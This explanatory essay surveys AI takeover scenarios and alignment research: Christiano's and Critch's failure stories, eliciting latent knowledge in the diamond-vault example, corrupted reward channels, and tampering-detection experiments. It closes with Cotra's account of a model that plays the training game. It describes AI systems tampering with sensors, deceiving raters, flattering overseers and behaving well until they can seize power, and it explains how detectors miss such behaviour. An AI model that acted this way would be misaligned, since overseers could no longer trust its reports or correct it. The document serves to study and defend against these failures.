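The word "outer" in the story's title comes from a distinction between two ways that training can go wrong. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) call a training objective outer aligned to the extent that it produces the behaviour people want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system's goal matches that objective. Clarke and Martin's example of an inner failure is human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about much else.

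Christiano's story describes an outer alignment failure, in which every system does what its training objective rewarded but the objective was wrong. Developers reward systems for outcomes that people will judge good, even in hindsight, and the systems come to want exactly that, so inner alignment holds. Each system searches for plans whose results will look good later, and succeeds. People still lose everything, because no system aimed to give them what they wanted.

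A reader complained that stories like this always assume an AI too dumb to tell a measurement from the thing measured. Christiano replied that the systems in his story understand the difference perfectly well. A system can know what its operators meant without wanting it. As a comparison, he asked whether people are like drug addicts for wanting play, love and friendship when they know these are poor approximations to how many descendants they will have.

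Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked Christiano to say exactly which machines were misaligned. Christiano answered that all of them were, because they take actions that they can easily tell their operators wouldn't want. The adviser running the Ponzi scheme knows that its clients will be unhappy within months. The watchdogs alarm or reassure people on request, whereas an aligned watchdog would explain how the sensors were likely to fail. Christiano was less attached to the word "outer" in his title, which he had used mainly to flag an assumption about how systems generalize from their training. He described outer alignment as a well-defined subproblem within certain approaches to alignment and a vague one elsewhere.

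The systems' goal determines what they have to corrupt. In the main version of the story, they aim to make the world look good to people, so they must control everything people might look at. Christiano names two alternatives.

In the first, a system aims to have its training record supply good data to the copy of itself being trained. It only has to seize the computers it runs on, rather than fool every camera in the world, because it can then make the record show anything. This is closer to reward tampering than to measurement tampering.

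In the second, training produces a system with some unrelated goal, which behaves well to gain power and use it later. This system needn't corrupt any sensor. It could succeed even if people saw everything it was doing, as long as they could no longer take back the resources it controlled.

Christiano expected both alternatives to fail earlier than the main version, since there is less for the systems to control. Both would give researchers more technical ways out, but building and hardening sensors would help much less. He knew that some researchers considered the main version very implausible because they thought a system would probably pick up one of the other goals first. He told the main version partly because he cared about outer alignment in particular and partly because it is simpler. He also thought that people who could stay well enough informed to survive this story would know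 roughly enough to prevent treachery.

Clarke and Martin also use outer alignment to explain why this story ends worse than Part I. They picture the training objective as a window through which an AI system sees the world, made up of human feedback and statistics. In Part I, the window is so large and detailed that AI systems can't easily kill everyone without it showing, so people have perhaps an even chance of survival. In the 2021 story, the window is smaller and easier to fool, so AI systems take control when they are less capable, after more accidents. This fits awkwardly with the story, since people spend years adding sensors. Whether AI systems can take control of the sensors may explain the different endings better than how much the sensors cover.

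### How likely Christiano thought it was

Christiano didn't present the story as his main prediction. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those axes, meaning that roughly one future in five or ten would go at least that far. Multiplying these figures wouldn't give the probability of the whole story, because the axes aren't independent. Harder alignment, for example, makes a bad outcome more likely.

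A society less competent than the one the story assumes might never reach the quiet ending. Christiano thought there was a likely family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier, with widespread fraud and theft by AI systems while the mechanisms for correcting them collapse. People there would at least know they were in trouble, whereas people in the 2021 story fix the visible failures so well that they have little reason to stop.

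Christiano guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to go from a somewhat weird world to an explosion in technology. The story takes about three, which felt a bit fast to him. With more time, people and their AI assistants would probably make much more progress on alignment than they do in the story, and he said this was the main reason the outcome was worse than he expected. One reader suggested that countries use AI negotiators to broker an international halt before the situation got out of control. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

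### Would something else go wrong first?

Wei Dai found the ending implausible because other failures seemed likely to arrive sooner. Nations, political factions and individuals would be aiming AI-powered propaganda at one another, and Wei Dai asked why this hadn't driven everyone mad. Wei Dai also asked why safety researchers weren't using AI to improve alignment, for instance by having AI advisers criticize each other's proposals. Wei Dai expected them to do so, but expected it to fail more subtly, through a series of "improved" schemes that eventually locked in wrong answers to philosophical questions.

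Christiano answered the second point by saying that researchers in the story do use such methods, or better ones, and that these methods produced the story's AI systems. He conceded that the story was more pessimistic than his default view about whether such methods would be enough.

He argued that the AI in the story is still aligned enough to defend people against propaganda. Automated filters would read most messages first and warn the recipient about their intended effect. Many senders would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attacker would lose something even if the filters caught only some attempts. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push someone into a belief for bad reasons, an equally capable defender can too.

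Wei Dai asked how a filter would tell a manipulative conversation about ethics from a sincere one. When people discuss what is right, they hope to change one another's minds, and there is no agreed test for which changes are errors. Christiano replied that people could postpone such questions until after the dangerous period, but he worried that they might not stop arguing on the internet in the meantime. He thought defence against manipulation might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

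Wei Dai's objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because every repair in the story depends on someone later regretting the outcome. A client who loses money complains, and the complaint leads to a penalty. Someone whom an AI system has thoroughly persuaded won't complain, so the chance of later discovery is close to zero from the start. Persuasion could therefore go unpenalized years before any machine attacked a camera. Filters would have to catch it in advance, and people would find it hard to check whether the filters had worked.

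### Critch's production web

Christiano wrote his story some months before he posted it. He posted it after seeing a similar story, the production web, which Critch had described in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch's story also ends with humanity losing to a vast automated economy, but the cause is competition between firms.

The story starts with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade mainly with each other because they can negotiate faster than people. Together they become self-sufficient, and within a few years most of them have replaced their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Each firm roughly aims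 to maximize production in its industry, and goods become extremely cheap.

Governments struggle to keep up with the firms, which switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, leaving no paper trail for auditors. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawyers can't easily show harm either, because the antitrust test is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting wonderful things for almost nothing. Eventually everyone realises that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for their basic needs. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

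People in this story are confused for a long time, and one of their proxies, consumer welfare, looks good while their prospects get worse. But nobody has to falsify a reading, because the goods and the growth are real. People learn the truth while they are still alive and well fed, but it doesn't help them. Better cameras might help them learn it sooner, which would be useful, but they would still have to find a way to stop the firms. In Christiano's story, the sensors hide the truth from people who might have acted if they had known it.

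Critch wanted to draw attention to robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend toward the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He retold the production web with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks automating themselves while regulators demand detailed reports. In that version, countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in each version. Aligning or shutting down one company would accomplish little, because another would take its place.

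Clarke and Martin point out that this story requires stronger competition than Christiano's. Its AI systems pursue output without trying to win human approval, so they cause more visible accidents, and the stronger competition is needed to explain why people carry on despite them.

### Misalignment or a failure to cooperate?

Christiano doubted that competition could do so much harm by itself. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AI systems were working for its shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive would presumably tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity. He concluded that the systems in Critch's story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read the story the same way.

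Critch replied by describing how a well-behaved AI executive might come to do harm. At first it meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 is almost 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

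Christiano considered it a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He also thought that competition was too weak to force the drift. Suppose one group saves 95% of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that the group's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply compounds in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he feared that early in the transition a faction that cared only about growth could gain an edge too small to alarm regulators, and that rivals would copy it.

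Carl Shulman argued that AI advisers that reliably tried to help their users and didn't lie to them would remove most of this risk. They would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition would kill them and everyone else. Those powers are few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept somewhat slower progress, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until people died out. He gave about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power.

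Another commenter proposed a disaster scenario in which the AI systems mostly meant well. Military AI systems that are bad at bargaining persuade their leaders, in good faith, to threaten automatic retaliation. A crisis then sets off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman answered that AI capable enough to receive such authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice if it couldn't, since they might assume that a system better than people in many fields was better in this one too.

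Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Critch's boards can bring about the disaster with aligned systems if the word means only following instructions competently. If it also means volunteering an honest account of where the instructions lead, the boards would at least know what they were choosing, but they might not stop. Christiano's own story gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its governments have good forecasts of what would happen if they halted alone, and those forecasts are a reason to keep going. Rohin Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that each story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if people fixed either one. Shah still guessed that an extra technical researcher would do more good on alignment, while Critch wanted more of them to work on cooperation, because technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what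 they wanted.

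## The diamond vault: when the cameras are the only evidence

Eight months after Christiano posted his story about machine-built sensors, he and two colleagues described a simpler version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that can protect a diamond from very sophisticated robbers. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI system to run it.

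The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage.

People judging plans by the camera footage would reject one that ends with an empty pedestal. But another plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or alter the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. If this footage matches that of a successful defence, nothing makes the search for a plan favour the defence.

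But to predict the false footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses but doesn't output. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. The question is about a physical fact, so they wouldn't have to settle what the AI wants or whether it is lying. Christiano and colleagues prefer this approach to adding more cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat those too.

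### Two ways to answer a question

The obvious first attempt is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, so they might start by letting a weak AI run the vault, since its plans would be easy to follow and any tampering would be easy to notice. They would then hope the reporter stays honest when a stronger system takes over and they can no longer tell what happened.

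At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description fits. A human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

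| Case | Is the diamond there? | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the robber never gets in | yes | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| Training: the robber walks out with it on camera | no | no | "no" | "no" |
| Training: someone visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | no | no | "no" | "no" |
| Later: the footage is a flawless fake | no | yes | "no" | "yes" |

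Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the ones people supplied. The two reporters have the same loss if people label every training case correctly, but the human simulator has a lower loss if people make mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a good fake fools them once. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 999.

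A preference for simpler models might not help either. If the predictor's picture of the world is very unlike a person's, translating it could be more complicated than imitating a person's guess. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of ways to collect better training data or favour honest reporters, and find a way for each to fail.

The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a strategy that received an honorable mention. The strategy uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as which hand the thief used. People couldn't correct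 it, because they don't know the truth in these cases.

Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in the score rules out a human simulator, and that developers would see no difference between the two reporters until the footage was false. This doesn't show that training would usually produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would come out of training. They work by a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a plausible world where it fails. One such world is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that world is.

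### The delusion box and corrupted rewards

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had studied a more abstract version of the problem in 2011. They imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its observations. An agent that wants reward can use the box to show itself the maximum reward forever. One that wants to reach a goal can show itself the goal, and one that wants to predict its observations correctly can make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that wants to learn about the world has no use for the box, because observations it has written itself tell it nothing new. These are idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so the argument is about which actions would best serve each goal, not about what present models do. The SmartVault system also differs from these agents because it deceives the people watching and can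 remain well informed itself.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put accidental and deliberate corruption into one mathematical model, two years before the paper on reward tampering that Everitt also led. Each state s, meaning a situation the agent can be in, has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward

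R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s is whatever the state does to the signal. Where the signal is sound, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is.

The paper's first result is that no agent can do reliably well if every kind of corruption is possible. Suppose the robot has 100 minutes to divide between the shower and the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 per minute in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world these readings are correct. In another they are reversed, so the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 per minute in the kitchen. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 100. It can therefore guarantee itself at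 most 50, which it does by dividing its time equally, whereas staying in the shower would earn it 100 in the first world and nothing in the second.

Everitt and colleagues state the general theorem in terms of regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows which world it is in. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any strategy

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the worst-case regret of the worst strategy.

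In the example, the worst strategy can lose 100, so no strategy is guaranteed to lose less than 50. The authors don't find this surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. But the theorem shows that any guarantee requires an assumption about which signals are sound.

An agent can still lose nearly all the available true reward when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can never get trapped, and high rewards are common. Both an agent that pursues observed reward and one that cares only about true reward, treating observed reward as evidence of it, can fail in these cases. Their average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states they lose about 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step.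 They fail because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't use other states to check a high reward observed in the shower.

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from other states, perhaps by watching an expert, reading stories about what people value, or getting occasional careful evaluations from a person. If at most q states give corrupt reports, the agent can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can get reports on each one from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, reports from five states are enough, because at most two are false and the remaining three or more all agree.

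Fewer reports can be enough if they agree. In the paper's smallest example there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and each reports on both. If both report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An agent that hears only each state's report on itself could rule out just one of the four possible combinations of values.

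Under this condition, five cameras settle whether the diamond is in the vault if people know that no plan can corrupt more than two of them. If a plan can corrupt all five, their agreement is not evidence that the diamond is there. Everitt and colleagues say that, without an assumption that limits corruption, an agent in their model can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The theorem therefore works well for separate faults, like a shower that affects only the robot standing in it, but helps less against a system that searches for whatever makes all the reports agree.

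The paper also considers making the agent search less hard for high reward. If 100 states show a high reward and two of those are corrupt, an agent that picks one at random has a 2% chance of picking a corrupt one, whereas an agent that seeks the single highest reading may go straight to a corrupt one. This helps only while the uncorrupted high-reward states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

### Two causes of the same picture

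People might also detect tampering by examining why the predictor expects a good picture. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes finding the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, using cases free of tampering, and then testing whether that reason still applies to each new plan. Several cameras normally agree because there is a diamond in front of them, but after tampering they agree because someone designed the pictures to match. If the predictor's internal calculations reflect this difference, people could detect it without asking a reporter.

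Writing for ARC in 2022, Christiano asked whether such a difference can always be detected in practice. Two mechanisms might produce the same output for different reasons, and there might be no reasonably fast way to tell which one produced it in a given case. He knew of no clear example, and the closest he could find comes from prime numbers.

The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. You pick a smaller number a, called the base, raise it to the power n, divide by n, and see whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every base, and most other numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The remainder would be 2 if 15 were prime, so 15 is not prime.

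The number 561 passes, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. By a theorem known as Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a^2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a^10 does when divided by 11, and a^16 does when divided by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

Therefore a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and hence by 561. Multiplying by a gives a^561, which leaves a remainder of a. This works for every base that shares no factor with 561, and the other bases also pass the form of the test given here.

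A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Mathematicians call numbers like 561 Carmichael numbers. There are only seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a number in that range that passes for every base is prime more than 99% of the time.

That reliability disappears if someone searches for a number that passes the test and also meets another condition. Suppose someone searches for a multiple of 3, larger than 3, that passes for every base. No prime meets that description, so the search can find only Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to good footage, a prime to a safe diamond and a Carmichael number to tampering. The extra condition stands for anything that makes real success rare and false success comparatively easy.

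Mathematicians can tell 561 from a prime with a better test. If a square number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime, the number being squared must leave 1 or −1. But 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1, 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test checks for these extra square roots of 1, and with a few random bases it reliably detects Carmichael numbers.

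So the example doesn't prove that some mechanisms are indistinguishable. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found efficient tests without its blind spot in the 1970s. The Fermat test gives no obvious way to build a better one. Training could similarly find a predictor that works well without finding the calculation that separates real diamonds from fake footage.

Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for it, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for mathematicians to look for one.

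If the claim is false, developers would also struggle to train an honest reporter. However much they rewarded truthful answers, training can't find a calculation that doesn't exist or would take too long to run. Researchers who examined the predictor's internals would face the same obstacle. In some sense, the predictor would contain no knowledge of whether the diamond was there, but the search could still use it to choose a plan that took the diamond away. Christiano found this situation extremely weird and thought its weirdness might point to a solution.

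The proposed solution relies on the part of the system that proposes plans. If people protect the cameras well enough that nobody could corrupt them by accident, a successful tampering plan has to come from something that is trying to tamper. People might be able to detect that aim even if the predictor can't tell the outcomes apart. One objection is that a plan can always be as simple as building another agent and leaving the tampering to it. Christiano answered that this other agent would still have to tamper deliberately, which gives people something to look for.

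### The first experiments on tampering

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research based an experiment on the vault. They built four collections of texts, each text paired with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome had happened. Each collection had a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which the measurements are sometimes all yes even though the outcome didn't happen. The detection methods could use the measurements but not the true answers for the untrusted set.

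| Collection | Outcome | Measurements | A false success | How the new methods did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | a Python program leaves a diamond object in its list | shine, hardness, printed contents | code adds an equally hard rock and rewrites the other two readings before a robber takes the diamond | all four beat the baselines |
| Stories | an AI earns its target profit | the bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | the AI fakes all three | three beat the baselines, none came near perfection |
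| Altered texts | a passage meets the last condition on a list | whether the rewritten passage has happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | other conditions cause similar changes | two beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Program correctness | a program does what its description asks | 5 to 10 test cases | a function meant to add x and y returns 2x, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | none beat the baselines |

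Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of false successes. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One baseline trained the model only on the trusted set. Another trained it to predict the measurements on all the data, hoping that it would be less confident about the false successes. The researchers also trained detectors on the true answers to get an upper bound.

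The best method overall uses failed tampering. If one reading shows the diamond is there and another shows it isn't, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering. On the diamond programs, this probe scored 0.93.

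Another probe, trained to separate trusted successes from all apparent successes in the untrusted set, scored 0.91. The assumption was that false successes would look stranger than real ones. Exclusion fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model but leaves part of the untrusted data out of its overall verdict, scored 0.89. The fourth method erases information about whether all the measurements were positive from the model's internal activity, then trains a probe on what is left.

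These are good scores for detectors trained without true answers for the harder cases. When the researchers set a cutoff meant to let through 5% of the false successes, the first two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper is inconsistent, though, about whether the methods come close to the ceiling on the diamond programs.

Roger and colleagues also tested a version of the stories with added text saying whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The method based on failed tampering failed on this version, probably because the probe had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something wrong instead of whether anything was wrong. A human simulator makes a similar mistake. Training the whole model for the task, instead of just a probe, worked much better on this version, with some variants scoring 0.9 to 0.95.

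In the other experiment, the researchers disguised the diamond programs by replacing Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The scores hardly changed, which suggests the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and very little on what they had learned about code. The 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the probe had found the model's knowledge of where the diamond was.

The setup also gives people several advantages. They have a large set of cases they know are free of tampering, and the model can already predict the measurements fairly well. Tampering often fails visibly in the diamond programs and the stories, but it leaves no strong evidence in the other two collections, where the methods did worse. The researchers weren't sure whether the worse results came from a weakness in the methods or from unrealistic data.

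The tampering was also artificial. The team wrote the diamond programs' tricks by hand, and GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. No system in the experiment was rewarded for tampering or had learned to avoid the detectors. The search in the vault would favour any plan that got past the detector, and Roger and colleagues left testing detectors against such a search to later work.

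### Looking for an unusual reason

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wider range of detectors on a simpler problem. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The experiment tests only whether a detector can identify when a model is producing its answer in an unusual way, because no measurement was false and no model was trying to deceive anyone.

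The detectors learned what normal activity looked like from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to pick out the Bob-type answers among hard questions with unfamiliar names. Some detectors could also use unlabelled hard questions, as developers might when improving a detector gradually. Others had to catch the odd behaviour the first time it appeared, which is harder and is the task that matters if a single failure would be a disaster. One common method measured how far a model's internal activity was from its average on the easy questions, allowing for how much that activity normally varies.

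Average scores on arithmetic ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 for both models, but scores on other tasks were erratic. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, no better than guessing. On judging the sentiment of a text, both were close to 0.5. Some of Llama's other low scores mean little, because it had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed the difference.

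An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, most detection scores fell and almost none rose. They suspect that the earlier detectors had partly been recognising a name. A detector that gives the right answers on test data may be relying on a clue that would be absent in a real case.

Using many detectors may not help much. Two that drew on the same internal activity succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. A pair that used different kinds of information had a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results. The theorem about corrupted rewards requires most reports to be sound, and several detectors with the same blind spot are little better than one. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods might be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes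 uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

Even a much better detector would have to handle honest plans that work in new ways. Suppose a flood threatens the vault, and the AI lifts the diamond out of the water and puts it back afterwards. The camera shows a diamond for a reason that never came up in the clean cases. A strict detector would raise an alarm, but one loose enough to allow the rescue might also allow some kinds of tampering.

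When tampering is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 95% of those plans but also flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it would flag 95 tampering plans and 4,995 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real. People would need other evidence to check each alarm, but in the vault they have only the footage.

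Roger and colleagues observed that failed tampering tends to leave contradictions, which suggests one possible way to separate rescues from tampering. Suppose a plan corrupts ten cameras, with a separate step for each. Each step can be kept or dropped, which gives 1,024 combinations, and in all but two of them some cameras show a diamond and others don't. Dropping steps from an honest plan may lose the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. People could therefore use the predictor to estimate what the cameras would show if parts of a plan were missing, and reject any plan that produced contradictions.

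This test has gaps too. A long plan has too many combinations of steps to check them all, though a sample might be enough. If the AI hires someone else to corrupt the cameras, its plan might contain a single decisive step, and dropping that step would remove all the tampering and leave no contradiction. The test could also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, dropping half of the AI's steps leaves some cameras corrupted and others intact, just as a half-finished tampering plan would.

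ARC hopes that the same approach could catch a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to seize power. But it is hard to decide what counts as that system's normal reason. If it protected the diamond throughout training because doing so helped it gain power, it may later steal the diamond for the same reason, and a detector that looks for a change of reason could find no change.

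## Cotra's 2022 story: a model trained to earn good ratings

In her essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained how ordinary training might produce a system that behaves well only until it can seize power. She used the story of an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. In Christiano's 2019 story, society's proxies stop tracking what people care about, and in his 2021 story, the world's sensors stop showing the truth. In Cotra's story, the model's own grade becomes unreliable. People check the model's work fairly well in the laboratory but badly once it is out in the world.

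### What the story assumes

Cotra argues that AI systems are more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold. First, companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without stopping before those models could defeat all of humanity. Second, a training method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks can produce a system that does frontier research by itself, given only bigger models and harder tasks. In this method, a company trains one large model on many kinds of work and rewards it for results that people and automatic tests rate highly. Third, companies are naive about safety, working hard on everyday problems such as offensive speech but taking only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

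Cotra found it plausible that the method would scale. She adopted the other two assumptions without believing them, because discussions of takeover kept turning into discussions of how people would respond to warning signs. Her conclusion therefore applies if nobody makes a special effort. Someone who expects companies to make one can accept her conclusion without expecting a takeover.

The story is simplified in other ways too. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run, keeps it off the internet until it is ready, then releases it into a world that AI has barely changed. Cotra thought it more likely that AI would develop gradually, through more specialised models that learn on the job, with no clear distinction between training and use. She kept the distinction sharp to make her argument easier to follow, and expected the argument to hold without it.

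Alex works at an ordinary computer, taking in images of the screen and producing keystrokes. Magma first trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at their desks. Finally, Magma uses reinforcement learning to train it on a wide range of tasks. Alex solves maths puzzles, plays chess and poker, writes software, answers questions for human raters and gives business advice. Its score for this advice depends partly on how sensible the advice sounds and partly on how things go when people follow it.

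Raters mark Alex down for lying or cheating. When researchers notice a new kind of bad behaviour, they create situations that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalize Alex when it does, and then test it on fresh cases. Eventually no test that Magma can devise shows Alex doing anything wrong.

By then Alex understands its own position, which Cotra calls situational awareness. A video game character has no such awareness, but a dog may know that it is less likely to get shouted at if it steals food when nobody is looking, and a literature student may know how a professor's politics affect the marks. Cotra expected Alex to understand its raters better than the student understands the professor, because it has received feedback from people throughout training, it can read about machine learning, and Magma wants it to be good at AI research.

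### Why honesty loses marks

Cotra says Alex learns to "play the training game", which means knowingly behaving in whatever way earns the most reward, including appearing safe. This strategy works because raters make systematic mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Cotra points out, the model would have scored better by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by explaining it. Magma's engineers presumably have false beliefs too. Alex can also gain by flattering its raters, or by improving what they notice at the expense of what they don't. For example, it might make a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but more likely to fail in a rare shortage.

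Suppose Alex answers 10,000 questions in training, and the raters hold false beliefs about 300 of them. An honest model would get 9,700 answers marked correct, while a model that plays the training game by saying what the raters believe would get all 10,000. If Magma hires better raters who are wrong about only 30 questions, the second model tells the truth 270 more times, but it still scores 10,000 to the honest model's 9,970. An honest model can match that score only if the raters never make a mistake that Alex can predict.

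In her *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers more ambitious ways of improving the grades. Magma could have Alex talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching. But the series has to end with the best-informed people Magma can hire. Alex could behave as if those people graded everything, and mislead them where it can.

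Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra thinks this would work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and settle the question, but less well in economics or policy, where a misleading argument can persuade intelligent people. Researchers hope to break hard questions into simple ones that nobody would get wrong, perhaps by having two AI systems debate. The only systematic study of debate she knew of used people in place of AI systems, and the dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

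Staged temptations are more promising. Suppose there are 30 questions on which Alex could gain a mark by lying, and Magma adds 100 traps that look the same but where a lie loses a mark. If Alex can't tell them apart, lying on all 130 gains 30 marks and loses 100, so Alex scores better by being honest. But if Alex can recognise even 10 of the real opportunities, lying on those alone gains 10 marks. Cotra expected a model doing original research to find such opportunities, because it would learn things that no person knew. If Alex found a security flaw using its own discoveries about computer hardware, it could be fairly sure that Magma hadn't planted the flaw as a trap.

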